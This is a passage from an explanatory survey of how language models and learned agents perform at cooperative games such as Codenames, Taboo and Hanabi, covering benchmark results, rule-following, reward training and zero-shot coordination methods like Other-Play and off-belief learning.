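The category boards come closest to testing discrimination alone. Both versions use words from obvious groups such as fish, fruit and furniture, so the associations are equally easy to find. When all the fish belong to one team, "fish" is a perfect clue, and every model won every game it completed. When the fish are spread over both teams, the neutral words and the assassin, the clue-giver needs a word that fits some fish and not others, and every model won less than a third of its games. The models' poor results on these harder boards were therefore not due to trouble finding associations. The study includes no human scores, so it is unknown how many of the harder boards a good human pair would win.

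Two other conditions test speed and safety separately. Without an assassin, a team can lose only by being too slow, and the seven models lost about a third of those games. With a rival that uncovers nothing, almost the only way to lose is to uncover the assassin, and the models lost about a quarter of those games. Against the fastest rival, a team must find nine words in four turns, or 2.25 correct words per turn. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that averaged more than two and the only one that won any of these games.

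The results for different types of word are less certain. Each type had only ten boards, so one game changes a model's win rate by ten points or more. All the models played the same ten, so a few hard boards would lower the average across models. Five of the seven models did better with concrete words than with abstract ones, but GPT-4o did slightly worse. Rare words were no harder than common ones, although the researchers had expected them to be, based on human players.

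In this study the clue-giver also listed its intended targets, which the guesser never saw, so readers can see where a misunderstanding began. In one game with abstract words, o3-mini gave the clue "beyond" for "afterworld", "existentialism" and "imposition". The guesser chose "extent", "endlessness" and "afterworld". The first two belonged to the rivals, and both fit "beyond" better than "imposition" does, so the mistake came more from the clue than from the guess. Over the whole game, o3-mini's clues led the guesser to four of the rivals' eight words, and the team lost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won on the same board with clues that covered one or two words each.

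In the reverse case, a guesser followed a clue that should have failed. A model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family gave the clue "wood" for "attic", "beam", "roof" and "carp", and another copy of the model, acting as guesser, picked "carp". Hakimov and colleagues suggest that the link was "carpenter". Like "Perry" for MEXICO and BERRY, the clue worked because the guesser shared the clue-giver's odd association, and a different partner might well have missed it.

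### Can a model improve its own clue?

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on a much smaller game. The board has three targets and three decoys, and the guesser gets a single clue. The guesser may choose one, two or three words, and gains a point for each target and loses one for each decoy. A perfect score is 3, and random guessing averages 0. The game has no assassin, rival or second turn, so it mostly tests association and discrimination.

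Each model first gave a clue. It then saw the clue again, with instructions to check whether the clue covered all the targets and whether it might suggest a decoy. The model then either kept the clue or replaced it. The guesser was another copy of the model and worked the same way in both conditions, so any systematic change in the score came from the clue.

| Model | Score with first clue | Score after review | Clues replaced |
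|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.89 | 2.07 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.20 | 1.29 | 85% |
| Mistral Large | 1.18 | 1.22 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 77% |

Over 400 games, the improvement was statistically significant only for the two Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro had the best first clues, replaced the fewest and gained the most. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced nearly all of its clues and did worse, so it was apparently not selecting the ones that needed replacing. The differences between models were much larger than the gains from review. According to Stephenson and colleagues, a 2024 study of GPT-4 found that several prompting methods, including step-by-step reasoning, made its clues bolder or more cautious without significantly improving the results.

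Gemini 3 Pro's first clue was not always the best it could find. But the review also gave the model more time to think, and Stav and colleagues did not test whether thinking that much longer before the first clue would have helped as much.

### Following the rules

A team can also fail by making invalid moves, regardless of its skill at the game. Hakimov and colleagues ran their games in clembench, a framework that Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) introduced for testing models on what they call dialogue games. A program called the Game Master gives each player the rules, passes on the messages and checks that every move is legal. It ends the game if a player keeps making invalid moves. The framework reports the share of games that reach a proper end separately from how well the players did in them, then multiplies the two averages to get an overall score. Nobody has to write reference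 answers in advance, and new boards or cards are easy to make, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the test during training.

DeepSeek-R1's Codenames results show why a model's completion rate should be reported separately from its win rate in completed games. DeepSeek-R1 won 53% of the games it completed, the highest rate of the 14 models that Hakimov and colleagues ranked. But 15% of its games ended early, mostly because it left out a required label such as "CLUE:", so it ranked below o3-mini, which never broke a rule. Stephenson and colleagues were more lenient, allowing ten attempts at each move, but they still dropped several smaller models whose play had often become random after repeated invalid answers.

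Guessers broke the rules more often than clue-givers. Across the 14 models, Hakimov and colleagues counted 65 games that ended because the clue-giver named a target that wasn't on the board. The guesser's three main errors ended 239 games. In 135 of those, the guesser repeated the clue as its guess, in 60 it named a word that wasn't on the board, and in 44 it made the wrong number of guesses. Most of these errors came from weaker models. These counts cover only illegal moves. In a completed game, either player may be at fault for a wrong guess, and none of the study's scores separate the two players' mistakes.

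The Taboo test in Chalamalasetti and colleagues has 30 cards and allows three guesses per card. A pair scores 100 for a correct first guess, 50 for a second, 33 for a third and 0 otherwise. Because the two players share a score, a low one could come from a poor description or poor guessing. In 2023, newer models followed instructions better and played better than older ones across Taboo and the other games in the set, but none was near the maximum score.

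*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) includes a game of Taboo in which Llama 3.1 405B played both roles and the target word was "ugly". The clue-giver described something "not pleasing to the eye", the guesser said "eyesore", and the Game Master reported the wrong guess and asked for another clue. The first clue passed the check even though "displeasing" was on the forbidden list. A stricter referee might have rejected "pleasing" because it shares a root with that word. Automatic referees can also be too strict. In Stephenson and colleagues' Codenames program, the referee rejected the clue "Education" because it contains "cat", a word on the board.

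### Obeying the rules and being understood

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) measured rule-following and clarity separately, using 194 cards from an Italian edition of Taboo. It tested two small models, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion. A description counted as legal only if it avoided the forbidden words and any words that shared their roots.

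Gemma's descriptions were legal 34% of the time when it wasn't told which words were forbidden and 91% when its instructions listed them. With the list, gpt-oss's descriptions were legal 97% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 72% when it did not. Blocking the forbidden words while Gemma was writing raised its rate to between 96% and 98%. Most of the remaining failures gave away the target itself, which the instructions had not expressly ruled out. A third method pushed Gemma's internal activity away from patterns associated with the forbidden words, without telling it what they were. With this method, only about 56% of its descriptions were legal.

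Eight people then tried to guess the targets from the models' descriptions and succeeded 31% of the time. They guessed correctly 23% of the time from descriptions written under instructions and 38% of the time from those written with words blocked. The researchers suggest that instructed models become too cautious and say too little. That is plausible, but with about 160 guesses in total, the difference could be chance.

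The gap between models and people is much larger. A model could follow the rules nine times out of ten while most listeners failed to guess the answer. When the same participants wrote careful descriptions for one another, the guessers were right 85% of the time. With spoken-style descriptions they were right 95% of the time, although 18% of those descriptions broke the strict rule about roots. The comparison is not exact, because the people and the models described different cards and the models were limited to 30 words.

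Candussio and colleagues also report that models are weak guessers, but this finding depends heavily on their method. They checked whether the first fragment of the target was among the ten most likely continuations after the description, rather than letting the models answer freely. By this measure, Gemma found the target for 30% of one set of human descriptions and gpt-oss for about 1%. It seems unlikely that gpt-oss, the larger model, understood almost nothing. It may have done badly because it was trained to reason before answering and had no chance to do so here.

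The only larger models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, described ten cards. When Gemma guessed, their descriptions scored 25% and 30%, and human descriptions of the same words scored 30%. Ten cards and one weak guesser are not enough to show whether the newer models describe words as well as people do.

### Training on word association

A program can check whether a Codenames clue worked, so the game can be used to train models as well as test them. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on a simplified version. They removed the neutral words and the assassin and split the game into single turns. Each board mixed two to six target words with two to six other words, usually from two different topics. Each model practised both giving clues and guessing.

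The reward for a set of guesses was

reward = (targets guessed ÷ all targets) − (non-targets guessed ÷ all non-targets) − (guesses not on the board ÷ all guesses)

Suppose there are four targets and four other words. A clue that leads to three targets and one wrong word scores ¾ − ¼ = 0.5, the same as a clue that leads to two targets and no wrong words. The formula rewards both association and discrimination, but it has no equivalent of the assassin, the word that immediately loses the game if guessed.

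When the model in training gave a clue, a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, guessed the words. This made it harder to earn rewards through private associations like "Perry", because the clue had to make sense to another model. The training may also have taught the models to give clues that suit Gemini in particular. The study does not test this, since it reports no Codenames scores after training.

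Deshpande and colleagues tested whether the training affected other tasks. After 230 training steps, the 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, most of them slightly. Its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 35.1% on a test that asks for one word linking three others, which is close to giving a clue. On Connections, a newspaper puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups, the share of puzzles it solved completely fell from 51% to 47%. After training, the model more often put one word in two groups, a mistake that its training had never penalised.

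On a 2024 mathematics competition test, the smallest model's score rose from 43% to 57%, while the largest model's fell from 80% to 67%. The test has 30 problems, so each change amounts to four answers. The researchers also did not train a comparison model with the same method on a different task, so any real gains may come from reward training in general, or from practice at reasoning step by step, rather than from the word game.

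## How well do AI agents play Hanabi, and where do they lose points?

Hanabi uses only five colours and five numbers, so it doesn't involve the word association that matters so much in Codenames and Taboo. Players have to keep track of what everyone knows, and a good hint conveys more than its literal content. Programs built for the game come close to a perfect score when they play with copies of themselves. In a large test of language models from 2024 and 2025, the best averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25.

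### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. Each player holds five cards in games with two or three players and four cards in games with four or five. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand but their own.

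On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names one colour or one number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. This uses one of the team's eight tokens, and discarding a card brings one back. A played card scores if it is the next one in its colour. Otherwise the team loses one of its three lives. Completing a colour also brings back a token.

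The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life. If the team draws the last card first, everyone gets one more turn before the game ends. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores 0, but many studies let it keep the points it had.

A team has too few hints to describe every card. *The Hanabi Challenge* counts at most 29 in a game: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. The team is trying to play 25 cards, and it takes two hints to reveal both the colour and the number of a card, although one hint can cover several cards. Careless discards also lose points. If both green 2s are discarded, the team can't play any green card above the 1 and loses four points.

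### A hint that means "play this card"

Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. *The Hanabi Challenge* gives an example with four players, here called Ana, Ben, Cara and Dan in order of play. On Ana's turn, Ben holds a red 1, which would start the red stack, and a yellow 1, which is useless because a yellow 1 has already been played. If Ana points out Ben's 1s, he won't know which to play, so she tells him which card is red.

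Taken literally, the hint gives Ben only the card's colour. Three of the ten red cards in a deck are 1s, so from the colour alone the card has about a 30% chance of being playable, and a wrong play loses a life. But Ben can also see that Cara holds a blue 1, which would start the blue stack. Ana could have used the token to hint at that card and gained a point. Her choice makes sense if Ben's red card is at least as useful, so he should play it. The reasoning guesser in the Rational Speech Act model takes the same step, but considers other words the speaker could have used instead of other hints.

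Experienced players go further with a move they call the finesse. Suppose Ana instead tells Cara that one of Cara's cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which the team cannot play yet, but Cara doesn't know its colour. The only 2 that would fit is the white one, so she will assume she holds that and try to play it. Ben moves before Cara and sees that her card is red. He reasons that Ana would give this hint only if he held the red 1, usually as his newest card. He plays that card without having received a hint, and Cara's red 2 then fits on top, so the team scores two points with one token.

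### Why researchers took up the game

*The Hanabi Challenge* proposed the game as a test for AI in 2019 because AI's best-known successes in games, in chess, Go and two-player poker, were all competitive. In those games, a program can look for a strategy that guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Hanabi offers no such guarantee, because the value of a hint depends on how the partner interprets it.

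This also makes the game hard to learn by trial and error. Extra meaning in a hint helps only if one player puts it in and another looks for it, so a team that does neither can get stuck, because no player gains by changing alone. And a team can't easily improve a code one signal at a time, because what a red hint means depends on all the other situations in which a player would give one.

*The Hanabi Challenge* reports that even human beginners hint at playable cards in their first game and play cards they can only partly identify. The paper interprets this as a sign that they are reasoning about each other's intentions, but notes that this is hard to quantify. It set two goals for AI researchers, a high score in self-play and good play with unfamiliar partners.

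The software that came with the proposal simplifies the game by reminding each agent, by default, what earlier hints have revealed about every card, including what they rule out. The designers considered remembering hints an uninteresting part of the game.

### Agents built for Hanabi

Some of the strongest early programs didn't use machine learning. HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, treats each hint as a code number. Each teammate has four cards, and HatBot can recommend playing or discarding any one of them, so there are eight possible recommendations, numbered 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, because the clue-giver can name either a colour or a number to any of four teammates. The clue-giver works out the best recommendation for each teammate, adds the four numbers and divides by 8. The remainder determines which kind of hint to give.

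Suppose the recommendations for the four teammates are 3, 6, 0 and 5. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so the clue-giver gives hint number 6. The fourth teammate sees the other three hands and works out their numbers, 3, 6 and 0. Only a 5 would bring the remainder to 6, so the fourth teammate's recommendation must be 5. The other teammates work out theirs the same way, so a single hint tells all four what to do, and its literal content hardly matters. A related program, WTFWThat, uses this kind of code to send facts about the cards instead of recommendations.

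The table shows average scores when copies of one agent play together. All rows but the last come from *The Hanabi Challenge*, which counts a game as 0 if the team loses all its lives.

| Agent | Type | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Hand-written rules | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat | Hand-written code | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
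| Rainbow | Learned, 100 million turns | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent | Learned, 20 billion turns | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | Learned, for two players | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| Best agents with search, by 2022 | Mixed | 24.62 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

Rainbow and the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent use general reinforcement learning methods, in which an agent improves by trial and error. With three or more players, neither matched the best hand-written programs, even after billions of turns.

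The Bayesian Action Decoder was the first learned agent to beat the hand-written ones with two players. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave both players a common way to work out what an action reveals. Each turn has four steps:

1. Both players hold the same table of probabilities for every hidden card. It uses only information that both have, so they always calculate the same numbers.
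2. From this table, a shared program picks a complete rule for the player whose turn it is. The rule names an action for every hand the partner might hold.
3. The player looks at the partner's actual hand and takes the action that the rule names for it.
4. The partner knows the rule and sees the action. Both players rule out every hand for which the rule names a different action, and update the table.

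If a player hints "red" only when the partner's newest card is playable, the hint raises the chance that the card is playable from perhaps 30% to 100%, whatever the card's colour. The trained agents settled on a similar convention. After a hint of "red" or "yellow", the partner played its newest card next more than 80% of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information the players had about their cards came from such conventions and the rest from literal hints and card counting. The agents averaged 24.17 points and got a perfect score in 59% of games. Their average falls to 23.92 if lost games count as 0.

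Keeping the probability table takes a lot of computation and some built-in knowledge of the game. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) introduced a method that needs less computation. A learning agent has to try random moves to discover better ones, but random moves make its signals unreliable. In the example above, if the clue-giver picks one of the 20 possible actions at random 80% of the time, a "red" hint raises the chance that the newest card is playable from 30% to only 72%. In Hu and Foerster's method, the agent makes its random move as usual, but during training its teammates also see the move it would otherwise have made. They can then learn from reliable signals while the agent keeps trying random moves. After training, the random moves stop and the teammates no longer need the extra information. The method set new records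 for learned agents with two to five players.

The last gains came from search, in which the agent simulates how the game might continue before it moves. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) attributes the best self-play results of the time to a search method called SPARTA, which used the Simplified Action Decoder as its starting strategy. SPARTA compares about 20 possible moves, and this took around four seconds per turn according to *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021). Planning the partner's reply as well is far harder, because a plan has to assign one of 20 replies to each of 20 possible moves, which makes about 20²⁰ combinations.

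*Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists the scores in the last row of the table. With three or more players, the best results came from adding search to WTFWThat, a hand-written program. These scores leave almost no room for improvement, because some deals make 25 points impossible, and the best known average for two players who cheat by looking at their own cards is 24.9.

Hanabi between copies of one agent has been close to solved since about 2020. Later methods such as Other-Play and off-belief learning instead train agents to play well with unfamiliar partners.

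### Language models and three ways of presenting the game

Language models usually have general knowledge of Hanabi but no special training in it. Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 of them in teams of two to five copies of the same model. For each way of presenting the game, every model played the same ten shuffled decks at each team size, for a total of 40 games.

The study used three scaffolds, called Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft. A scaffold is the set of prompts, memory and computed aids around the bare game. Suppose a player holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, and a teammate gives the hint "red". The Watson prompt records that the second card is red, and the Sherlock prompt also includes the fact that the first card is not red. With Mycroft, the players have to work that out and write it down for later turns.

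| Scaffold | What the model receives each turn | What it has to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Bare state (Watson) | The stacks, discards, tokens and other hands, and what hints have directly revealed about every card | Work out what the hints rule out, and choose a move |
| Engine deductions (Sherlock) | The same, plus the colours and numbers each card could still have, advice on strategy and instructions to calculate probabilities | Calculate the odds and choose a move |
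| Own memory (Mycroft) | The stacks, discards, tokens and other hands, direct hints about its own cards, every move since its last turn, its own earlier notes and the same advice | Work out what every player knows, keep the notes correct, and choose a move |

When a model is given only the current state of the game, the score measures whether it knows how to play and can draw simple conclusions. When the game engine provides deductions and the prompt includes a strategy, much of the logic is already done, so the score depends more on judgement. When the model has to keep its own notes from turn to turn, it does most of what a human player does, and one wrong note can cause mistakes on later turns.

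In the study's sample prompts, only the own-memory scaffold lists the recent moves. With the other two, a model can see that a teammate has identified a card as red, but not who gave the hint or when. Ben could infer that his red card was playable because he knew what else Ana could have said at that moment. A model that sees only the current state of the game has much less to base such an inference on.

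### What the models scored

When given the game engine's deductions, the best reasoning models averaged about 15 to 18 points. xAI's Grok-3-mini scored 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four, while OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher than Grok-3-mini with two. Scores mostly fell as the number of players increased. When given only the game state, reasoning models still generally averaged more than 13, while the other models scored below 10. R3D2, a text-based agent trained specifically for Hanabi, averaged at least 20 with two to four players.

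Many of the weaker models had trouble with basic play. One put a green 5 on a green stack that had reached only 2, saying this would add three points. Llama 4 Maverick took so many risks that its games lasted only 20 to 25 turns, compared with more than 60 for most models. Nearly all the models that did not reason before answering played worse when given more help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.1 points lower on average with engine deductions than with only the bare game state. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions confused these models. In one game, a model played a yellow 5 much too early, apparently because the advice to save 5s had made it overrate the card.

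Reasoning models mostly scored higher with the richer scaffold, but the deductions may not be the reason. In a separate test, Grok-3-mini played one five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 points with a prompt from an earlier benchmark that lists the possible colours and numbers of each card, and 15.4 when the researchers removed those lists. It did best, at 16.1, when the prompt included the lists and told it to calculate probabilities step by step. With only ten runs of one deal per prompt, these small differences could be due to chance, but the test provides no evidence that the lists help on their own.

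Ramesh and colleagues report that experienced human players score about 18 to 23 points. The best models scored lower than roughly three-quarters of the 80,699 human games in their data, which were logged on the board-game website BoardGameGeek. An earlier version of the study, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, described experienced players as consistently scoring above 20. Comparisons between the people and the models are loose, partly because they played different deals. According to *The Hanabi Challenge*, people can also pick up information from a partner's eye movements or hesitation, and online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which distorts records of human play.

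The scoring also inflates the scores of reckless teams, because teams that lost all their lives kept their points. This adds about a quarter of a point for an agent as reliable as the Bayesian Action Decoder, and probably more for a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played aggressively until it had lost two lives and sometimes lost the third before the deck ran out.

Newer models have replaced all of those tested, and no comparable Hanabi benchmark of models released in 2026 seems to have appeared yet. Epoch AI has tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on another card game, Earthborne Rangers. Detailed advice from an experienced player helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives, and they remained well below the expert human level of 20. This suggests good advice still doesn't guarantee good play, but it reveals little about how these models would handle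 a partner's hints.

### Bookkeeping or misunderstanding?

The four strongest models also played using their own memory to track the game, without the engine's deductions. Compared with their scores when given those deductions, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, Grok-3-mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each. Both setups gave the same strategy advice, so most of the drop probably comes from having to keep track of the game. The drop may understate that effect, because the own-memory setup also gave the models the list of recent moves, which should have helped them.

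Engine deductions raised o4-mini's average score by only 0.6 points over the bare state. With its own memory, it scored about 3 points less than with the bare state, so the lack of deductions cannot fully explain the drop. It also had to reconstruct what its teammates had learned from hints, which the bare state had supplied, and errors in its own notes may have misled it.

The notes were often wrong. Ramesh and colleagues had another copy of o4-mini compare them with the correct deductions in five-player games. On a scale from 0 to 1, o4-mini's deductions scored 0.33 for accuracy and Grok-3-mini's scored 0.57. These grades are rough. In one example, the judge criticised o4-mini for ignoring a teammate's discard, although o4-mini's notes were right about every colour in that teammate's hand.

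That example shows how a team of five o4-mini copies, numbered 0 to 4, lost points. Five turns earlier, Player 1 had correctly noted that three of its cards were neither 2s nor yellow. On its current turn, it failed to keep track of this and listed 2 as a possible number for all three cards and yellow as a possible colour for one of them.

Player 1 also missed two certain points. Player 2 knew that one of its cards was blue, and Player 4 knew that one of its cards was white. The cards were a blue 2 and a white 1, both playable. The team had two hint tokens left, and telling either player the number would have fully identified the card. Player 1 had noted both colours correctly, yet it wrote that no hint would lead to a safe play. This was a planning mistake that better memory would not have prevented.

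In the same round, hints failed to convey "play this card". Player 3 had just told Player 4 which card was white. The white stack was empty, so Player 4 was in much the same position as Ben with his red card, but gave Player 2 the hint about the blue card instead of playing the white one. Player 0 then pointed out two red cards in Player 1's hand while the red stack was also empty. Going by the cards in view, each had a 50% chance of being a playable 1, or 43% for a player who had forgotten that they could not be 2s. Considering why Player 0 chose this hint could have raised the estimate. Player 1 wrote only that the cards might be red 1s, and nothing about what Player 0 meant, then kept both and discarded another card. Keeping them was not clearly wrong, since the hint did not show which of the two to play and could have been a warning to keep them.

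Ramesh and colleagues chose this example to illustrate poor tracking, so it doesn't show how common each kind of mistake is. The scores give a rough idea of the proportions. The four models scored between 1 and 4 points lower when they relied on their own memory. Even with engine deductions, the best averages were about 7 points below those of the specialised agents. Much of that gap must come from poor planning, missed meanings and the lack of a shared code like those of WTFWThat and the Bayesian Action Decoder.

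In another experiment, several copies of a model advised the copy that chose the move. To try to supply the missing inference, one adviser read teammates' intentions from the history of the game. With five players and the richer scaffold, the team scored 0.8 points more than when the model chose among five attempts of its own. With two players, scores were erratic, with one game reaching 23 points and a few ending below 10. The researchers blamed the history adviser's speculation and removed that adviser from the two-player games.

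## Why can a team that plays well with itself fail with a new partner?

The near-perfect Hanabi scores come from agents playing with copies of themselves. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested how agents score with other partners. They used the Simplified Action Decoder to train 12 agents for two-player games. The agents differed only in their random starting values and in small details of network design. Each agent averaged about 24 points out of 25 with its own copy, but the agents averaged 2.52 when paired with one another.

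All 12 agents had learned to play Hanabi, but they gave hints different meanings. One agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard their first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

### How private codes arise

Self-play starts from almost random behaviour, so early in training one copy of the agent may happen to hint "blue" slightly more often when its partner's leftmost card is playable. The partner then gets a slightly higher reward by playing that card after "blue". This makes the hint more useful, so the first copy gives it more consistently, until the accidental pattern becomes a rule. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) uses this code as its example of a trick that works only between familiar partners. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination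 in Hanabi*, call such codes "handshakes".

Hanabi's rules treat its five colours identically, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to rearrange the colours in a code, and agents using any one version score equally well with copies of themselves. The Bayesian Action Decoder agents used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean "play your newest card". There are ten ways to pick two colours out of five, so a second run that settled on the same kind of code would have a one in ten chance of picking the same two.

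### The lever game

Hu and colleagues reduced the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. If they pull the same lever, they get its reward; otherwise they get nothing. When every lever is worth 1.0, the strangers can only choose at random, so they match one time in ten, for an expected reward of 0.1. In a second version, one lever is worth 0.9 and the other nine are still worth 1.0.

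| What both players do | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Pick any of the ten levers at random | 0.099 |
| Pick one of the nine 1.0 levers at random | 0.111 |
| Pick the 0.9 lever | 0.9 |
| Pick a 1.0 lever they agreed on beforehand | 1.0 |

The second row is 1/9 × 1.0, rounded to 0.11 in the paper. The strangers score about eight times as much by choosing the lever with the lower reward, because it is the only one they can both single out.

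A player needs very little confidence in the stranger to make this choice. If the stranger picks the 0.9 lever with probability q, picking it too earns 0.9q on average, while picking any other lever earns (1 − q)/9. The 0.9 lever is better whenever q is above about 11%.

In the lever game from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1.0 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers do best by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest. Self-play agents learn to choose a 1.0 lever instead, because two copies can settle on the same one during training. Over 30 training runs, they scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, which could have settled on a different lever.

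The argument assumes that nothing distinguishes the nine levers from one another. Two people facing a real row of levers might both pull the one on the far left. Other-Play is meant for cases where the players share no such cue.

### Other-Play

Other-Play changes self-play so that a code based on arbitrary labels stops working during training. It has four steps:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of exchanging labels without changing the rules or rewards. In Hanabi these are the 120 rearrangements of the colours.
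2. At the start of each training game, the program picks a random rearrangement for each player. What one player sees as blue, the other may see as green.
3. Both players follow the same strategy, each in its own colours, and receive the team's score.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the strategy to raise the average score over many rearrangements.

In symbols, the method looks for the strategy

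π* = argmax E [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, and φ is a symmetry drawn at random. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂) instead.

In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine levers that pay 1.0. An agent that always pulls lever 3 has a partner whose "lever 3" could be any of the nine, so it earns 1/9 on average. The symmetries leave the 0.9 lever in place because no other lever pays the same amount, so agents that always pull it earn 0.9 every time. Other-Play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with new partners.

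In Hanabi, adding Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left self-play at about 24. Training the agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable, instead of using Other-Play, raised cross-play to 17.65, perhaps because the task encourages agents to rely on what hints literally reveal. With both changes, cross-play reached 22.07.

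Some private codes remain after training with Other-Play. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours doesn't change that rule, but there is no reason to expect another agent to use it.

The method also assumes that the designers know the symmetries and have all agreed to use Other-Play. Hanabi's colour symmetry is obvious, but Cui and colleagues point out that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard in general. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them, including some that do more than exchange labels.

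Most tests vary only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, but independent designers would also write different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, another cooperative game, using 11 implementations that differed in details such as the learning-rate schedule. Agents averaged 4.89 when paired with others from the same implementation and 4.85 when paired with those from different ones. The small difference is reassuring, though one team wrote all the variants and tested them on only one game.

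### Off-belief learning

Other-Play lets agents develop codes and removes those that depend on labels. The method in Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), *Off-Belief Learning*, starts with no code at all. At its first level, an agent learns the value of a move as follows:

1. It samples a hand it might be holding, given everything it has seen. The sampling treats the partner's earlier moves as random, so it uses what each hint literally revealed and ignores why the partner gave it.
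2. It tries the move in this imagined game.
3. The partner replies with the current version of the strategy being learned, not at random.
4. The agent adds up the points from both moves and its estimate of what will follow, and updates the value of the move.

Write π₀ for the random strategy and π₁ for the one being learned. The value of a player's history h is then

V(h) = E [ V^π₁(s) ], with s drawn from B^π₀(s | h)

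where s is a full account of the game, hidden cards included, and B^π₀ gives the probability of each s if every past move had come from π₀. The agent explains the past by random play and plans the future with a competent partner.

Hu and colleagues tested this on the cat-and-dog game that Hayler and colleagues later gave to language models. Bob treats Alice's light as random, so he learns nothing from it and takes 0.5 points for declining to guess. Alice therefore expects 0.5 points from using the light, 1 from ending the game and 5 from removing the wall so that Bob can see the animal. Agents from ten separate training runs all removed the wall. Self-play agents used the light, and scored 10 in about half of the pairings and −10 in the rest.

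Removing the wall makes sense only if Alice expects Bob to play competently. If she expected his next move to be random as well, removing it would be worth −5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about −4.8, so she would end the game for 1 point instead. Agents that learned to play with a random partner ended the game this way.

The 2021 paper proves that, for a given starting strategy and a fixed amount of randomness in choosing moves, off-belief learning has only one solution. Designers who use it independently should therefore arrive at the same strategy, which self-play does not guarantee.

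A second-level player interprets past moves as those of a first-level player instead of a random one. A first-level player tends to share useful facts, so a second-level player can infer that a card its partner hinted at is probably useful. Each further level builds on the one below. Conventions therefore reappear, but every training run should develop them in the same order. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi from the 2021 paper, where a game counts as 0 if the team loses all its lives.

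| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 2.37 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 0.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 0.17 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 0.25 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 0.34 |

The agents in the first row also differed from one another in network design, so their result is not directly comparable with the others. With three players, level 4 averaged 23.02 in cross-play and Other-Play averaged 17.36.

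The first level's score shows how well a team can do using only literal information. These agents knew for certain both the colour and number of more than 60% of the cards they played. For another 28%, they knew only the number, but the card was safe to play whatever its colour.

Off-belief learning needs no list of symmetries, but it does need a game in which players take turns and some actions reveal facts by themselves, as a Hanabi hint does. For games with simultaneous moves, the paper *Off-Belief Learning* suggests putting the moves in order and hiding the first from the second player. This would not help strangers coordinate in the lever game. If the second player assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random, each 1.0 lever has an expected score of 0.1 and the 0.9 lever only 0.09. The second player therefore picks among the 1.0 levers, the first player expects this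 and does the same, and their expected score is again 1/9. Each method can leave in place arbitrary choices that the other removes.

### Reading the game as text

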